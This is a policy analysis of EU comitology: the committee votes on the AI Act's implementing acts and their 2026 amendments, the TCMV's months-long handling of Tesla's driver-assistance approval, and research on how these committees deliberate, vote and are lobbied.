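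The public can see more at the drafting stage. In a report on the regulation, the European Commission (2016) announced that it would publish draft implementing acts for four weeks of public comment before the committee voted. It has done this for AI measures, and outsiders have commented. But the chair can amend a draft until the last moment, so the committee may approve a different text from the one people commented on.

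### The AI Act's implementing acts

The AI Act gives the Commission various implementing powers. In the table, "general-purpose models" are models, such as those behind chatbots, that people can use for many tasks, and a "sandbox" is a programme in which a company develops and tests a new AI system under an authority's supervision.

| Article | What the committee votes on | Position in December 2026 |
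|---|---|---|
| 37 | Suspending or withdrawing a certification body's status when its own state fails to act | Available case by case |
| 41 | Common specifications | Not ready when the Act was amended in July 2026 |
| 50 | Common rules on labelling AI-generated content | Only if the voluntary code proves inadequate; approval of the code itself removed in 2026 |
| 56 | Approval of codes of practice for general-purpose models, giving them "general validity" in the EU | Removed in 2026; a power to set common rules if there is no adequate code remains |
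| 58 | Rules for sandboxes | Draft published; scope widened in 2026 |
| 60 | Contents of plans for testing high-risk systems in real conditions | Power kept in 2026 |
| 68 | Creation of the scientific panel | Adopted March 2025 |
| 72 | Template for monitoring a system after sale | Removed in 2026; guidance due by September 2027 |
| 92 and 101 | Procedure for evaluating general-purpose models and fining their makers | Adopted July 2026 |

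By early December 2026 the Commission had therefore completed at least two of these measures. The first, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), created the scientific panel and capped it at 60 members.

The second has more direct consequences for companies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission examines a general-purpose model and prepares a fine. The Commission can demand access to the source code and to the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and can require the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot track what the examiners do. Companies have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The public consultation on the draft closed on 9 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation*.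 The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July, and Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August as the date it took effect.

Most of this is procedure, which suits a committee of officials well, but one provision goes further. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, it lets the Commission order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, on the basis of a first look at the evidence. The AI Act already allowed the Commission to ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, so this kind of power was not wholly new. Still, Article 11 exists for questions such as whether an implementing act may let the Commission order these measures so early, and a company subject to such an order would probably take that question to the Court.

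The sandbox rules have taken longer. The Commission asked for comments until 13 January 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*), and in March the EU's data-protection watchdog sent formal comments on the draft (EDPS, 2026). In July, Parliament and the Council changed the article on which the draft was based. The measure must now also cover how sandboxes are governed, including the role of data-protection authorities, and member states have until August 2027 to have a sandbox running. Under the amended text, the measure still has to go through the examination procedure (Future of Life Institute, *Article 58*).

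Common specifications would give the committee its largest say over what the Act requires. Future of Life Institute's *Article 41* sets out when the Commission may write them. The Commission must first have asked the standards bodies for a harmonised standard, and the bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request, or produced standards that "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". The Official Journal must also not yet cite a standard on the subject, and the Commission must not expect it to do so within a reasonable period. The Commission has to consult the advisory forum while drafting.

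The fourth kind of failure lets the Commission respond to standards that avoid the hard choices. If JTC 21 delivered a standard that required companies to choose and record their own error rates, the Commission could judge that this did too little for fundamental rights, refuse to cite it, and draft a specification with actual limits. National officials would then vote on those limits. A specification is also more binding than a standard. Companies that follow it get the same presumption of conformity, but those that do not must justify that their own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal the specification once it cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements, so specifications are a stopgap and private standards remain the normal route.

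Common specifications were late too, and in July 2026 the legislators gave this as one more reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission has reason to be cautious about writing limits itself, since it would be openly responsible for choices it had asked others to make. The threat of the Commission taking over may still be useful, because it gives standards bodies a reason to finish their work and to take fundamental rights seriously.

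### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amendments ended the committee's votes on codes of practice for general-purpose models, on labelling codes and on the monitoring template. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists the replacement of certain implementing acts by Commission guidance among the main changes. In all three cases the Commission must now take "utmost account" of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The Board, like the committee, consists of representatives of the member states, so many of the same governments still give their views, but they can no longer block the Commission by voting.

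In the amending regulation, Parliament and the Council reasonably argue that binding uniform conditions are worth having only where they are strictly necessary, and that a voluntary template lets companies fit their monitoring to their own systems. The loss of the committee's vote matters little for a template but more for codes of practice, because companies can show that they comply by relying on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

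Elsewhere the amendments gave elected politicians more control. A new paragraph in Article 2 allows other product law to replace parts of the Act's high-risk requirements where it protects people equally well. Deciding when protection is equal takes a good deal of judgment, and the legislators left the decision to delegated acts, due by August 2027, which Parliament can veto. They also chose delegated acts for the AI rules in machinery law, although there Parliament has only two months to use its veto, or four with an extension.

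They were less careful with another new power. Article 75d allows the Commission to adopt implementing acts on how companies under investigation by its AI Office may see the evidence against them. Articles 41 and 58 expressly require the examination procedure for their measures, but Article 75d names no procedure. The 2011 regulation covers only measures that a law places under the member states' control, so the Commission could argue that it needs no committee vote here.

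The Act also leaves some contentious decisions outside the committee. When a national authority restricts an AI system it considers dangerous and another country's authority objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified, normally within six months. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the Commission to consult the authority and the company concerned, but does not provide for a vote. If the Commission finds the restriction unjustified, the country must withdraw it. An authority that loses such a dispute cannot seek allies in a committee, unlike one that doubts a vehicle approval.

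## What happened when Tesla's driver-assistance system went to such a committee?

National officials who doubted Tesla's driver-assistance system could look for allies on the TCMV, a committee that took up the case in May 2026 and had still not voted on it by early December. Because the committee meets in private, much of what the public knows about the disagreement comes from emails and letters that Reuters obtained through records requests.

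Tesla first offered the system in Europe as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving. The car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on city streets and motorways, while sensors check that the driver is watching the road and has hands free to take the wheel. A driver who keeps looking away gets warnings and is eventually locked out of the system temporarily.

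### The Dutch approval

Tesla approached RDW in late 2024. It needed an exemption from UN Regulation No 171, which does not allow a car to start manoeuvres by itself on city streets and rural roads while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024) requires the manufacturer to prove equivalent safety and explain why its technology conflicts with the rules. RDW decided that Tesla had met these conditions and granted a provisional approval on 10 April 2026. It then had to send the same information to the Commission and the other member states.

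RDW gave its fullest public account of its reasons in June, after the minister appeared in the Dutch parliament. It reported more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, some of it in extreme weather. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD against data from the newest Teslas without it, and its experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. After the approval, it required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch cars with the system had covered about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents".

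Comparing new Teslas with other new Teslas is sensible because it removes differences in the cars' age and equipment, but the distances are short. In the safer European countries, roughly five people die on the roads per billion kilometres driven, so ordinary driving would produce about 0.1 deaths in 24 million kilometres. A system ten times as dangerous would produce about one, and would still have a 30% chance of producing none. Minor crashes are more frequent and would provide more evidence, but in its account RDW doesn't give the crash counts for the two groups, define a relevant incident, or specify whether the system was switched on for the whole distance.

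Test driving also differs from daily use. A test driver knows that the system is on trial, but a commuter who has owned the car for months may have stopped thinking about it. One of the nine questions ETSC sent to RDW was how it had assessed the risk that drivers come to rely on the system too much over days, weeks and months. RDW relies on strict driver monitoring to address this risk, and ETSC asked for evidence that the monitoring works, including when the driver is holding a phone.

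How safe the system looks depends on the comparison. Tesla has compared it with the average American driver, while ETSC wants a comparison with cars that have only the emergency braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires. RDW described it in April as safer than other driver-assistance systems and in June as "at least as safe". Article 39 requires a level of safety equivalent to that of the rules from which the manufacturer wants an exemption. The system could pass one of these comparisons and fail another. RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters in April, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively," but without the file outsiders cannot tell how RDW got from its comparison to the legal one.

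### What a yes or a no would do

If the Commission authorises the approval after a vote in the TCMV, the approval becomes valid throughout the EU for at least 36 months. The Commission can attach restrictions, such as a maximum number of vehicles. Because the general rule blocking Tesla is a UN regulation, Article 40 would then oblige the Commission to propose amending it, and the amendment would apply to every manufacturer.

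ETSC based its case on this link. In a letter of 30 April to Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's executive vice-president for industrial strategy, it called the vote "a major policy decision" because, under Articles 39 and 40, a yes vote would commit the Commission to seeking hands-off driving in towns for everyone. ETSC asked for public discussions on whether that is desirable, and wanted the Commission to call a vote only after they had produced a consensus.

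ETSC is right about what the two articles require but somewhat overstates their effect. Article 40 obliges the Commission to propose an amendment, but the other countries that take part in the UN system can still refuse it. The exemption route isn't new, since Ford already has an approval under Article 39 for hands-off driving on motorways. Requiring consensus would also let any participant, including a rival carmaker, hold up a product indefinitely. ETSC's argument is much stronger on the question the committee has to answer. Article 39 requires officials to judge whether the system is safe enough, but doesn't call on them to consider whether people want cars that drive themselves through towns, supervised by a driver who may be losing concentration.

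American evidence has been part of the dispute from the start. ETSC pointed out that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had two open investigations into FSD, one of them into traffic violations such as running red lights. It also quoted the head of the US transport accident investigation agency, who had concluded that hands-off systems are mainly "convenience features rather than safety enhancements". RDW replied to such points that the European and American versions are not comparable because European cars run different software. If that is right, it weakens both ETSC's argument from the American investigations and Tesla's argument from American crash statistics.

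According to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a rejection would invalidate the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have granted. Under Article 39, however, a provisional approval ends six months after the Commission adopts an implementing act refusing authorisation, and that act must also go through the committee. A vote that ended in no opinion would not be a refusal, so the national approvals would stay in force while the Commission amended the draft or appealed.

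### Seven months without a vote

At the first meeting, on 5 May, RDW explained its decision to the other countries' officials. EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* describes the meeting as purely informational. Afterwards, the national authorities were to study what RDW had given them, according to electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026). The committee scheduled a second discussion for 30 June, and the Finnish agency Traficom then expected a vote in October. But Loupia's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (2026) reported that the agenda for 6 October set aside 25 minutes for further discussion and included no vote.

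The next meeting moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December without explanation, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). The meeting's draft agenda is the first to mention a vote, and only a "possible" one. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make safety-relevant changes before it can have EU-wide approval.

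While the committee waited, individual countries approved the system. Under Article 39, a national authority can accept another country's provisional approval for its own territory by informing the authority that granted it in writing. Lithuania and Estonia were early to do so, and Slovenia became the sixth EU country to allow the system without testing it, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD*. In June, ETSC urged national ministers to hold off until someone other than the manufacturer had publicly answered its questions. By late November, twelve countries, including Italy, had approved the system. Each approval gave another government a reason to defend RDW's judgment without necessarily adding evidence that the judgment was right.

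The two largest countries, Germany and France, bargained with Tesla instead of recognising the Dutch approval. France at first opposed the system in its existing form, and in September it announced its own tests. Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, met Tesla the same month. In October he called for fast approval across the EU, and his ministry reported that it had agreed with Tesla on a limit to how far the car may exceed the speed limit, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Under pressure from these and other governments, Tesla tightened its monitoring of drivers and dropped the name Full Self-Driving, which the German ministry considered misleading. On 4 December the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced that France would vote yes. His ministry had also asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French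 roads.

### What the records requests brought out

The regulators' emails contained the kind of frank, mixed opinions that privacy is supposed to encourage. Besides the Swedish and Finnish worries about speed and ice, Nordic officials asked how the car would cope with moose and whether drivers could get round the features meant to stop them using a phone. Some regulators were impressed. A Danish regulator, Frank Schack Rasmussen, wrote that the test cars "did perform very well" in Copenhagen's rush hour, and a Dutch colleague praised the system's handling of the traffic around the Arc de Triomphe.

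Tesla has a lot at stake, since its European sales fell 27% in 2025. Ivan Komusanac, a Tesla policy manager, lobbied the Swedish authorities four days after the Dutch approval, before they had seen any documentation. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had already used a shareholders' meeting to encourage customers to press regulators. Norwegian officials received so many emails that one of them complained of the effort it took to answer "misled consumers". Komusanac apologised to that official and wrote that such emails usually do not help the approval process.

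*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla also pushed RDW, the authority testing its system, to scale back the review and balked at a €365,000 bill. This is evidence that Tesla tried to influence the review, but showing that it succeeded would require comparing the tests RDW first planned with those it carried out. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) concludes in its subtitle that the pressure is working, and the later change in France's position fits that reading. But France and Germany shifted their positions while Tesla was making concessions on speed and monitoring, which could explain their support as well as lobbying could.

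Reuters also examined the safety figures Tesla gave to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands. Komusanac's email to the Swedes included slides claiming that Teslas using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. The Star's *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* explains that Tesla counted crashes that set off the airbags for its own cars, while the American rate also included much milder ones. If two equally safe fleets each have ten crashes over the same distance, and two of the ten set off the airbags, counting two for one fleet and ten for the other makes the first look five times as safe. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and lacks newer safety equipment.

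The slides also included the claim that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives, a figure based on replacing every American vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, with a Tesla. Loupia (2026), in *Tesla met la pression sur les régulateurs européens*, reports that seven road-safety researchers examined the studies Tesla gave to European authorities and found no proof that the system saves lives.

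RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics", but did not say whether it had assessed Tesla's American figures. Its comparison of new European Teslas avoids both main flaws in those figures, if it counted crashes in the same way for each group. The greater danger may be in countries that did no testing. When Greece announced that it aimed to approve the system, a Greek regulator cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" showing a large drop in accidents, and the transport ministry would not say whether the data came from Tesla.

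### How fast may the car go?

Drivers can set FSD to exceed the posted speed limit by a margin that Tesla calls a speed offset. Tesla has cut the maximum offset from the original 50% to 10%. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the car could go 75 km/h before the change and can now go 55. Compared with a car travelling at 50 km/h, one at 75 carries more than twice as much energy into a collision, and one at 55 about a fifth more.

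On 30 April the Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the country's main roads, wrote to the TCMV that letting automated systems systematically break speed limits "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits". The letter, quoted in a June report in Claims Journal, recommended a vote against the system unless Tesla removed this feature. A 10% margin does not meet that condition. A different body, the Swedish Transport Agency, casts Sweden's vote, and in June it was still working out its position.

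Danish and Estonian officials held that the driver is responsible for keeping to the limit, whatever the car can do. An Estonian official said his country had approved the system on that basis, even though speeding remained a concern. On this view, the offset is like an accelerator pedal, which also allows a driver to speed. In the Swedish view, the system differs from a pedal because the manufacturer designed it to keep breaking the limit after the driver makes a single choice.

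Research could establish how many more people a car injures at 55 than at 50, and whether a car that keeps strictly to the limit provokes dangerous overtaking. It could not settle how much extra danger to pedestrians is acceptable for a quicker journey, or whether a company may design its product to break the law because many customers already do. Public authorities have settled part of this, since a speed limit is a decision about how much speed to allow on a given road. An offset of any size reopens that decision, even though the driver can still be fined.

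The 10% figure came out of talks between Tesla and the German ministry. It may be a reasonable compromise, close to the margin that police in many places tolerate. But pedestrians and cyclists had no part in those talks, and Stan's account gives no reason for choosing 10% over 5% or zero. If the TCMV approves the system with this margin, a figure negotiated by Tesla and one country's ministry will apply in 27 countries, including Sweden, whose road authority asked for no margin.

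### Why Tesla is not "three votes short"

A country that approves the system for its own roads has not committed to vote for it in Brussels. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, nevertheless treated national approvals as yes votes, counting 12 countries in favour after Italy's approval in November, three short of the 15 Tesla needs. Estonia approved the system in the spring but in June had yet to decide how it would vote. Conversely, Germany's minister promised to push for EU-wide approval when Germany had not recognised the Dutch approval.

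The count also leaves out the second condition, that the states in favour must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The twelve countries represent about 28.7%, according to Faisal. If three more countries the size of Luxembourg joined them, Tesla would have the 15 states it needs but less than 30% of the population.

France and Germany therefore matter far more than any three small countries. If they and all twelve voted yes, the share would rise to about 62.5%, on round population figures for 2025. Tesla would then have 14 states and need one more with at least 2.5% of the EU's people, such as Spain or Poland but not Luxembourg. The twelve votes are not certain either, and if Italy abstained, the share would fall below 50%.

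### A more open forum in Geneva

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, developed UN Regulation No 171. It meets in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe. Governments make the decisions, but carmakers' associations, consumer groups and other organisations can attend and submit papers, and the UN publishes the documents. ETSC describes the forum's task force on driver assistance as public, and proposed discussing hands-off driving in towns there before the TCMV votes.

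The two bodies handled similar objections differently. When the United Kingdom and Japan asked the task force to pause its work on these systems, ETSC learned of the request in time to cite it in its letter of 30 April. The Swedish Transport Administration sent its objection to the TCMV the same day, but the public learned of it only on 19 June, after a freedom-of-information request.

However, access to WP.29 has not given ETSC what it wants. ETSC had already raised serious concerns about a further expansion of the rules that the forum was about to adopt. The meetings are long and technical, and a carmaker can usually afford to send more engineers than a charity can. WP.29 also does not answer to a parliament, so its openness does more to improve the debate than to give voters control.

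Part of the difference is justified, because WP.29 writes rules for all manufacturers and seldom needs to see one company's secrets, while the TCMV is judging a file that contains them. But officials could keep Tesla's test data confidential and still discuss in public whether the EU should seek hands-off driving in towns. They could do so in the Commission's working group on automated vehicles, which ETSC named as an alternative to Geneva.

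### How well did the closed procedure do?

The committee did not seem to automatically approve what Tesla sent it. Governments that held back their support obtained a lower speed margin, stricter monitoring and a less misleading name. They might not have obtained more through a public hearing. Several governments also explained their positions in public, and the Dutch minister had to answer to parliament for RDW's decision.

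The delay is weaker evidence of careful scrutiny than it seems, because the public does not know what caused it. Officials may have spent the months examining RDW's data, or waiting for the French and German governments to finish bargaining. Meanwhile, the system was allowed on the road in countries that accepted the Dutch approval, and their number grew as the delay continued.

The file also drew public scrutiny in large part because Tesla is famous. Reuters followed it for months and filed records requests in several countries, some with strong traditions of public access to documents. Few of RDW's approvals could attract that kind of attention, and a less famous company with the same product might have passed through the same committee almost unnoticed. Even with this scrutiny, Tesla could speak more freely than the regulator. Before the approval, Tesla announced on X when it expected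 to receive it, and RDW felt obliged to respond, although it normally doesn't comment on applications because the information can move markets.

The negotiations covered speed, monitoring and the system's name, all of which a manufacturer can adjust. In April, ETSC had asked whether people should share their streets with cars whose drivers have their hands off the wheel, but that question got no public hearing at EU level. Voters in France and Germany know what their governments want because two ministers announced it. If a country's ministers stay silent, its citizens will not learn from the committee's summary record how their country voted.

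## What has research found about how these committees behave?

The Tesla file is one case, and it was easier to follow than most because the company is famous. Lawyers and political scientists have studied the EU's committees since the 1990s, mainly to find out whether national officials reason together towards a shared answer or bargain for what their governments want. The case for the committees rests on the quality of their decisions if officials reason together, and on the governments that instruct them if they bargain. A company that wanted to capture a committee would supply arguments to the officials in the first case and persuade ministers in the second.

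### Two accounts of the same meetings

Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer gave the optimistic account in a 1997 article, reprinted in Weiler and Kocjan's *European Community System* (2004). They studied the Standing Committee on Foodstuffs, where national delegates voted on the Commission's detailed food rules. The same delegates often met for years, negotiating a food law first and its detailed rules later. Over time, Joerges and Neyer argued, the delegates came to understand each other's difficulties and looked for solutions that worked for everyone. Their ministries often had no fixed view, and some delegates shaped their government's position or simply went round it. German civil servants called a similar body, the committee of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, the "Committee of Permanent Traitors". Joerges and Neyer had conducted 45 interviews, sent out about 100 questionnaires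 and read hundreds of documents, and they described their results as preliminary.

Joerges and Neyer called their ideal "deliberative supranationalism". A national parliament answers to its own voters, so it has little reason to consider foreigners harmed by its rules. A committee in which each government must justify its position to the others gives those foreigners a hearing. Suppose a country bans a food additive that only foreign producers use. The other delegates can ask for evidence of a health risk, and the Court of Justice had already ruled that governments must defend such bans with scientific research, not general conjecture. Joerges and Neyer offered this ideal as a standard for judging and designing committees, not as a claim that every committee already met it.

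The political scientist Mark Pollack gave the rival account in a 1995 paper and later in a 2003 book, *The Engines of European Integration*. Governments delegate to the Commission because they cannot settle every detail themselves, but the Commission has its own aims, such as freer trade within the single market. So governments set up committees to watch it, and choose stricter procedures where they have more to lose. If Pollack is right, a committee may rarely object only because the Commission proposes what it expects governments to accept.

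Both accounts predict that committees will approve nearly everything, so they are hard to tell apart from the outside, and not much easier from the inside. Joerges and Neyer conceded that nobody can measure how much influence an argument has compared with the interest behind it. An official who cites a toxicology study may find it convincing, or may be protecting a chemical company at home. Joerges and Neyer concluded that the law should force officials to give good arguments whatever their motives. Capture is hard to detect because an official whom a company has captured may make the same arguments as one it has honestly persuaded.

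### Good arguments without an audience

In his epilogue to a 1999 collection on EU committees, the legal scholar Joseph Weiler objected that even when officials deliberate well, citizens cannot hear the argument, join in, or vote out the people who won it. He still considered the committees important. A passage that Weiler and Kocjan reprint quotes him as calling comitology, the EU's committee system, central to "the democratic life of the Union". Mark Rhinard's *The Democratic Legitimacy of the European Union Committee System* (2002) similarly rated the committees better at getting things done than at meeting democratic standards.

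The foodstuffs study also gives reasons to doubt that all delegates had an equal hearing. The Commission set the agenda and decided when to consult the EU's scientific committee on food. Delegates sometimes had only a few weeks to respond to a proposal, and all but one of those who commented thought the Commission too pushy or too free with its powers. Scientific evidence was the most persuasive kind of argument in the committee, so countries without the laboratories to produce it found it hard to object. Delegates seldom discussed who would pay for a rule. Joerges and Neyer interpret this partly as a sign of the powerful states' dominance, since strict safety rules tend to favour countries whose industries already meet them. A debate that admits only scientific arguments may be an excellent way to decide how toxic an additive is, but it is a poor way to decide how much risk pedestrians should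 bear for the sake of drivers, because the pedestrians may have no study to cite.

If the control account is right, the public's part depends on each official reporting home to someone who pays attention. In *Accountability Deficits in European 'Comitology' Decision-Making* (2010), the Dutch political scientist Gijs Jan Brandsma used surveys of Dutch and Danish committee members and their superiors. He found considerable gaps, with some superiors hearing or asking little about what their officials did in Brussels. Outsiders could not easily fill these gaps from the Commission's public register. When Brandsma, Deirdre Curtin and Albert Meijer checked it for *How Transparent are EU 'Comitology' Committees in Practice?* (2008), they found the committees' disclosures uneven and often incomplete.

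A committee might fail by both standards at once. An official whose ministry is not paying attention is free to reason with colleagues, as Joerges and Neyer hoped, but the same freedom makes him a good target for lobbyists, whose influence nobody at home would notice.

### What surveys and voting records show

Blom-Hansen and Brandsma (2009), in *The EU Comitology System*, surveyed the Danish and Dutch representatives on nearly all the committees that existed in 2006 and found evidence of both deliberation and bargaining. Which one dominated depended on the issues a committee handled. An earlier paper from the same survey, Brandsma and Blom-Hansen's *The EU Comitology System* (2008), describes the Commission as both a mediator between governments and an advocate for its own policy, to a degree that varies with the constraints of the procedure. The survey covers many committees but only two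 of the 25 governments, and officials may overstate how open they are to argument.

Fernández-Pasarín, Dehousse and Plaza (2021), in *Comitology*, collected 7,337 committee votes from 2008 to 2013. Committees approved the European Commission's draft in 97% of them and rejected it in nine, or about one in 800. In nearly all the rest, the committee gave no opinion.

Approval did not always mean agreement, and in 23% of the votes at least one government voted against or abstained. The same three researchers, Dehousse, Fernández Pasarín and Plaza, had already found dissent in over a quarter of the votes in 2008. Their paper *How consensual is comitology* (2014) argues that scholars should study disagreement separately from outcomes, because a committee can approve a draft that several members dislike.

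To measure how strong the opposition was, they used an index:

opposition = (votes against + half the abstentions) ÷ all votes

An index of opposition in these committees runs from 0, when every country agrees, to 1, when every country votes against. In 2008 the European Commission proposed rules on using antimicrobial substances to clean poultry carcasses. Countries then had 345 votes in all, distributed roughly by size. No country voted in favour, countries with 316 votes opposed the draft and those with 29 abstained, which gives an index of 0.96. Such strong opposition was very rare. In about nine out of ten contested votes, the opposition was too small to block anything. The index understates some of the resistance because it counts an abstention as half a vote against, although an abstention makes a qualified majority just as hard to reach as a vote against does.

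Fernández-Pasarín and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.06) in the records between how often a committee met and how often it was unanimous. This counts against the idea that officials come to agree because they spend time together. Delegations also changed from one meeting to the next, so many officials had less time to form the bonds Joerges and Neyer described. The type of procedure mattered more. After the 2011 reform, governments dissented in 21% of votes under the examination procedure but in fewer than 1% under the advisory procedure, where their votes cannot stop the Commission. This fits Pollack's view that governments choose strict procedures for matters they expect to fight over. It could also mean that officials don't bother to dissent when dissent has no effect.

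In about a quarter of the votes, at least one country was counted in favour without taking part. The share of votes in which at least one country was unrepresented, and so neither deliberated nor provided oversight, fell from 44% in 2008 to 20% in 2013.

### Quiet files and contested ones

Averages hide large differences between subjects. Governments dissented in about half of the votes on climate and the environment and in two-thirds of those on tax and customs, but in only 17% of those on health and food. Yet three of the four votes with the strongest opposition were on health and food. One very busy committee on medicines, where national agencies usually agree in advance, kept the health and food figure low.

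Finke and Hansen (2022), in *Contested comitology*, found the same split using a statistical method that sorts cases into groups. They describe "two worlds of comitology". The first consists of technically complex cases that attract little political interest and hardly any dissent. The second consists of politically prominent cases, in which the Commission mobilises a lot of its own expertise and about 35% of votes involve dissent. This largely reconciles the older accounts, because researchers who study the technical cases will tend to find experts solving problems, while those who study the prominent ones will tend to find governments defending positions.

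It is harder to predict which world a file will belong to. If ministers fought over a law, their officials might be expected to keep fighting over how to apply it. *Unveiling Inconsistency* (Fernández Pasarín and Font, 2021) matched 2,726 committee votes from 2009 to 2018 with the 184 Council votes that adopted the underlying laws.

| Vote on the law in the Council | Committee later unanimous | Committee later divided |
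|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 751 | 327 |
| Divided | 1,185 | 463 |

Officials disagreed in 28% of the later committee votes when ministers had disagreed about the law, and in 30% when ministers had been unanimous. Disagreement in the Council was therefore almost useless for predicting disagreement in the committee.

Fernández Pasarín and Font suggest that officials use their expertise to resolve what ministers could not, with help from a Commission that wants agreement. That would reflect well on the committees. But ministers may have fought over one article of a law, while most of the measures under it concerned forms and deadlines. The figures are not detailed enough to tell which explanation is right. They also don't show whether the same governments dissented at both stages, because the register does not show how each country voted.

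The lack of voting records for each country also limits research on capture. Researchers would need those records to test, across thousands of files, whether governments with a large chemical or car industry vote differently from the rest, and whether they change sides after meeting a company. Evidence instead has to come from single cases in which someone obtained the emails.

All these records also include only drafts that the Commission put to a vote, by which time most of the bargaining is over. On the Tesla file, governments obtained a lower speed margin and stricter monitoring before the committee had voted. If the committee then approved the file overwhelmingly, the voting record would not show that resistance. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence on whether committees scrutinise drafts or rubber-stamp them.

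### Lobbyists and the need for data

Few researchers have studied lobbying of committees. Nørgaard, Nedergaard and Blom-Hansen (2014), in *Lobbying in the EU Comitology System*, chose two cases where they thought lobbying was very likely, and interviewed 11 people. In one case, the Commission was deciding how many free carbon permits each industry would receive, based on the emissions of its most efficient producers. For this it needed production data, which Eurometaux, the metal industry's European association, could get from its members. Eurometaux gained a series of private meetings with the Commission as well as a place at the open ones.

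The other case concerned airport body scanners. The airports' association, ACI Europe, wanted airports to be free to choose whether to install them. It approached the Commission while officials were drafting the rules. Once the draft reached the committee, ACI Europe asked its national members to contact their governments' representatives. It could therefore reach officials whom the public would have had trouble identifying. In both cases, associations for a single sector generally got closer to officials than broad business federations did, because they had technical details that officials lacked.

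The study measured access, not whether the lobbying changed the rules. It covered only business groups, so it cannot show how a consumer group would have fared. Truijens and Hanegraaff (2023), in *It ain't over 'til it's over*, argue that the implementation stage may structurally favour business and well-funded organisations over smaller groups, and use the EU's industrial emissions directive as an illustration. In bne IntelliNews' *Watchdog warns EU climate policy risks capture by corporate lobbying* (2026), campaigners go further and warn that companies gain disproportionate influence as climate policy moves from targets to detailed rules. The mechanism is plausible, since companies know most about the details and the public pays least attention to them, but one illustrative case and a campaign report do not establish how often this happens.

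### When governments disagree about values

The best-known example of a committee that could not decide comes from the EU's process for approving genetically modified crops. A company applies to sell a crop, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses its safety, and the European Commission drafts an authorisation for governments to vote on. According to *Rethinking the constitutional architecture of EU executive rulemaking* (2024), governments never agreed on any of these drafts between 2004 and 2015. The Commission adopted authorisations anyway.

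More research on each crop would probably not have ended the deadlock. Governments had economic, cultural and ethical concerns, such as what kind of farming a country wants, but the vote followed an assessment of safety. A minister who accepted EFSA's findings but whose voters disliked the crops had no convenient way to say so, and abstained or voted no. ETSC raised a similar problem with the Tesla vote, complaining that a safety test leaves no room to ask whether people want such cars in towns.

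Since 2015, the EU has let national governments ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy. This was a sensible way to handle a disagreement about values, because countries could differ without pretending that they disagreed about toxicology. Imports of modified food and feed stayed under the old system because national bans would interfere with the single market, and the deadlock over them continued.

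Glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, divided experts as well as governments. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans", while the EU's food and chemicals agencies did not consider it a carcinogen. They differed partly because the cancer agency relied on published research, while the EU assessment also drew on unpublished studies by manufacturers. Like the pathologists who re-read the dioxin slides, the experts had to judge which evidence to count and how much weight to give it.

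In November 2017 the appeal committee approved a five-year renewal with votes from states representing barely more than the required 65% of the EU population, because Germany had switched from abstaining to voting yes. Its agriculture minister, Christian Schmidt, had made the switch against the wishes of the environment minister, and Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly rebuked him. In 2022 a one-year extension failed to win a qualified majority, but the Commission adopted it. In 2023 the EU agencies' assessments again favoured renewal. Neither the regular committee nor the appeal committee delivered an opinion, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years, with conditions and restrictions.

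Parliament could do little. It has objected to draft implementing acts more than 80 times since the 2011 rules took effect, often over modified crops and pesticides, and its 2017 objection to the glyphosate draft did not prevent the renewal of the herbicide's approval. The Council first used the same right in 2021, and the Commission then removed the provisions the Council had criticised. The Commission had much more reason to listen to national governments, because their officials would vote on its next draft. Two years before the glyphosate dispute came to a head, Mendes titled her discussion of implementing acts "out of the radar of democracy".

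### Who takes the blame

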